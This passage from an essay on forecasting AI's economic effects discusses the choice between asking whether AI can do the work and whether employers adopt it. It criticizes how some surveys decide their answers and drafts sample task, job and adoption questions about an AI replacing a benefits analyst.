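7. **Feasibility or adoption:** whether AI has to be able to do the work or employers have to be using it.

The last choice matters even to people who expect rapid progress. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports on a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and superforecasters that ended in February 2026. In the survey, most experts expected significant progress in AI but no economic transformation in the near term.

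A forecasting question also needs a way to decide its answer. The Automated Coder milestone is weak here because it depends on a choice that no company faces, as a reader pointed out to the AI Futures Project. The Forecasting Research Institute instead lets its panel decide whether AGI exists, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes another of the panel's questions, which asked what share of future panelists would say that progress had been rapid. That share is not the probability of rapid progress. The organizers corrected their description of the question but maintained that the error did not affect their main findings.

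For the benefits analyst, a question about a task could be:

> By the end of 2030, will a commercially available AI system reconcile 100 health insurance invoices with payroll deductions at least as accurately as the median of ten experienced benefits analysts? The invoices come from randomly chosen American firms with 200 to 1,000 employees. For each invoice, the system receives the payroll file and a page of instructions, but no onboarding or human help. The system may cost no more than an analyst's pay for the same work. Two auditors grade the results without knowing who or what produced them.

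A question about the job would have to cover much more:

> If ten firms of this size each give their only benefits analyst's job to a commercially available AI system by the end of 2030, will it do the whole job at least as well as the previous analyst at eight or more of them? The system is allowed three months to learn from the firm's records and staff. Over the following year, people may spend no more than two hours a week checking, correcting or doing any of its work. The system must cost no more than the analyst's pay and benefits. At each firm, the head of human resources and an outside auditor judge the results.

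The limits, such as two hours a week, are somewhat arbitrary, but stating them lets forecasters disagree about AI rather than about what "replace" means. Both questions are about feasibility. The second is conditional on firms trying, because otherwise the answer could be "no" simply because none had tried.

Someone asking about adoption could drop the trial and ask whether AI systems will hold more than half of these positions by the end of 2030, under the same limit on supervision. A forecaster could, without contradiction, answer 95 percent to the task question, 40 percent to the job question and 5 percent to the adoption question.
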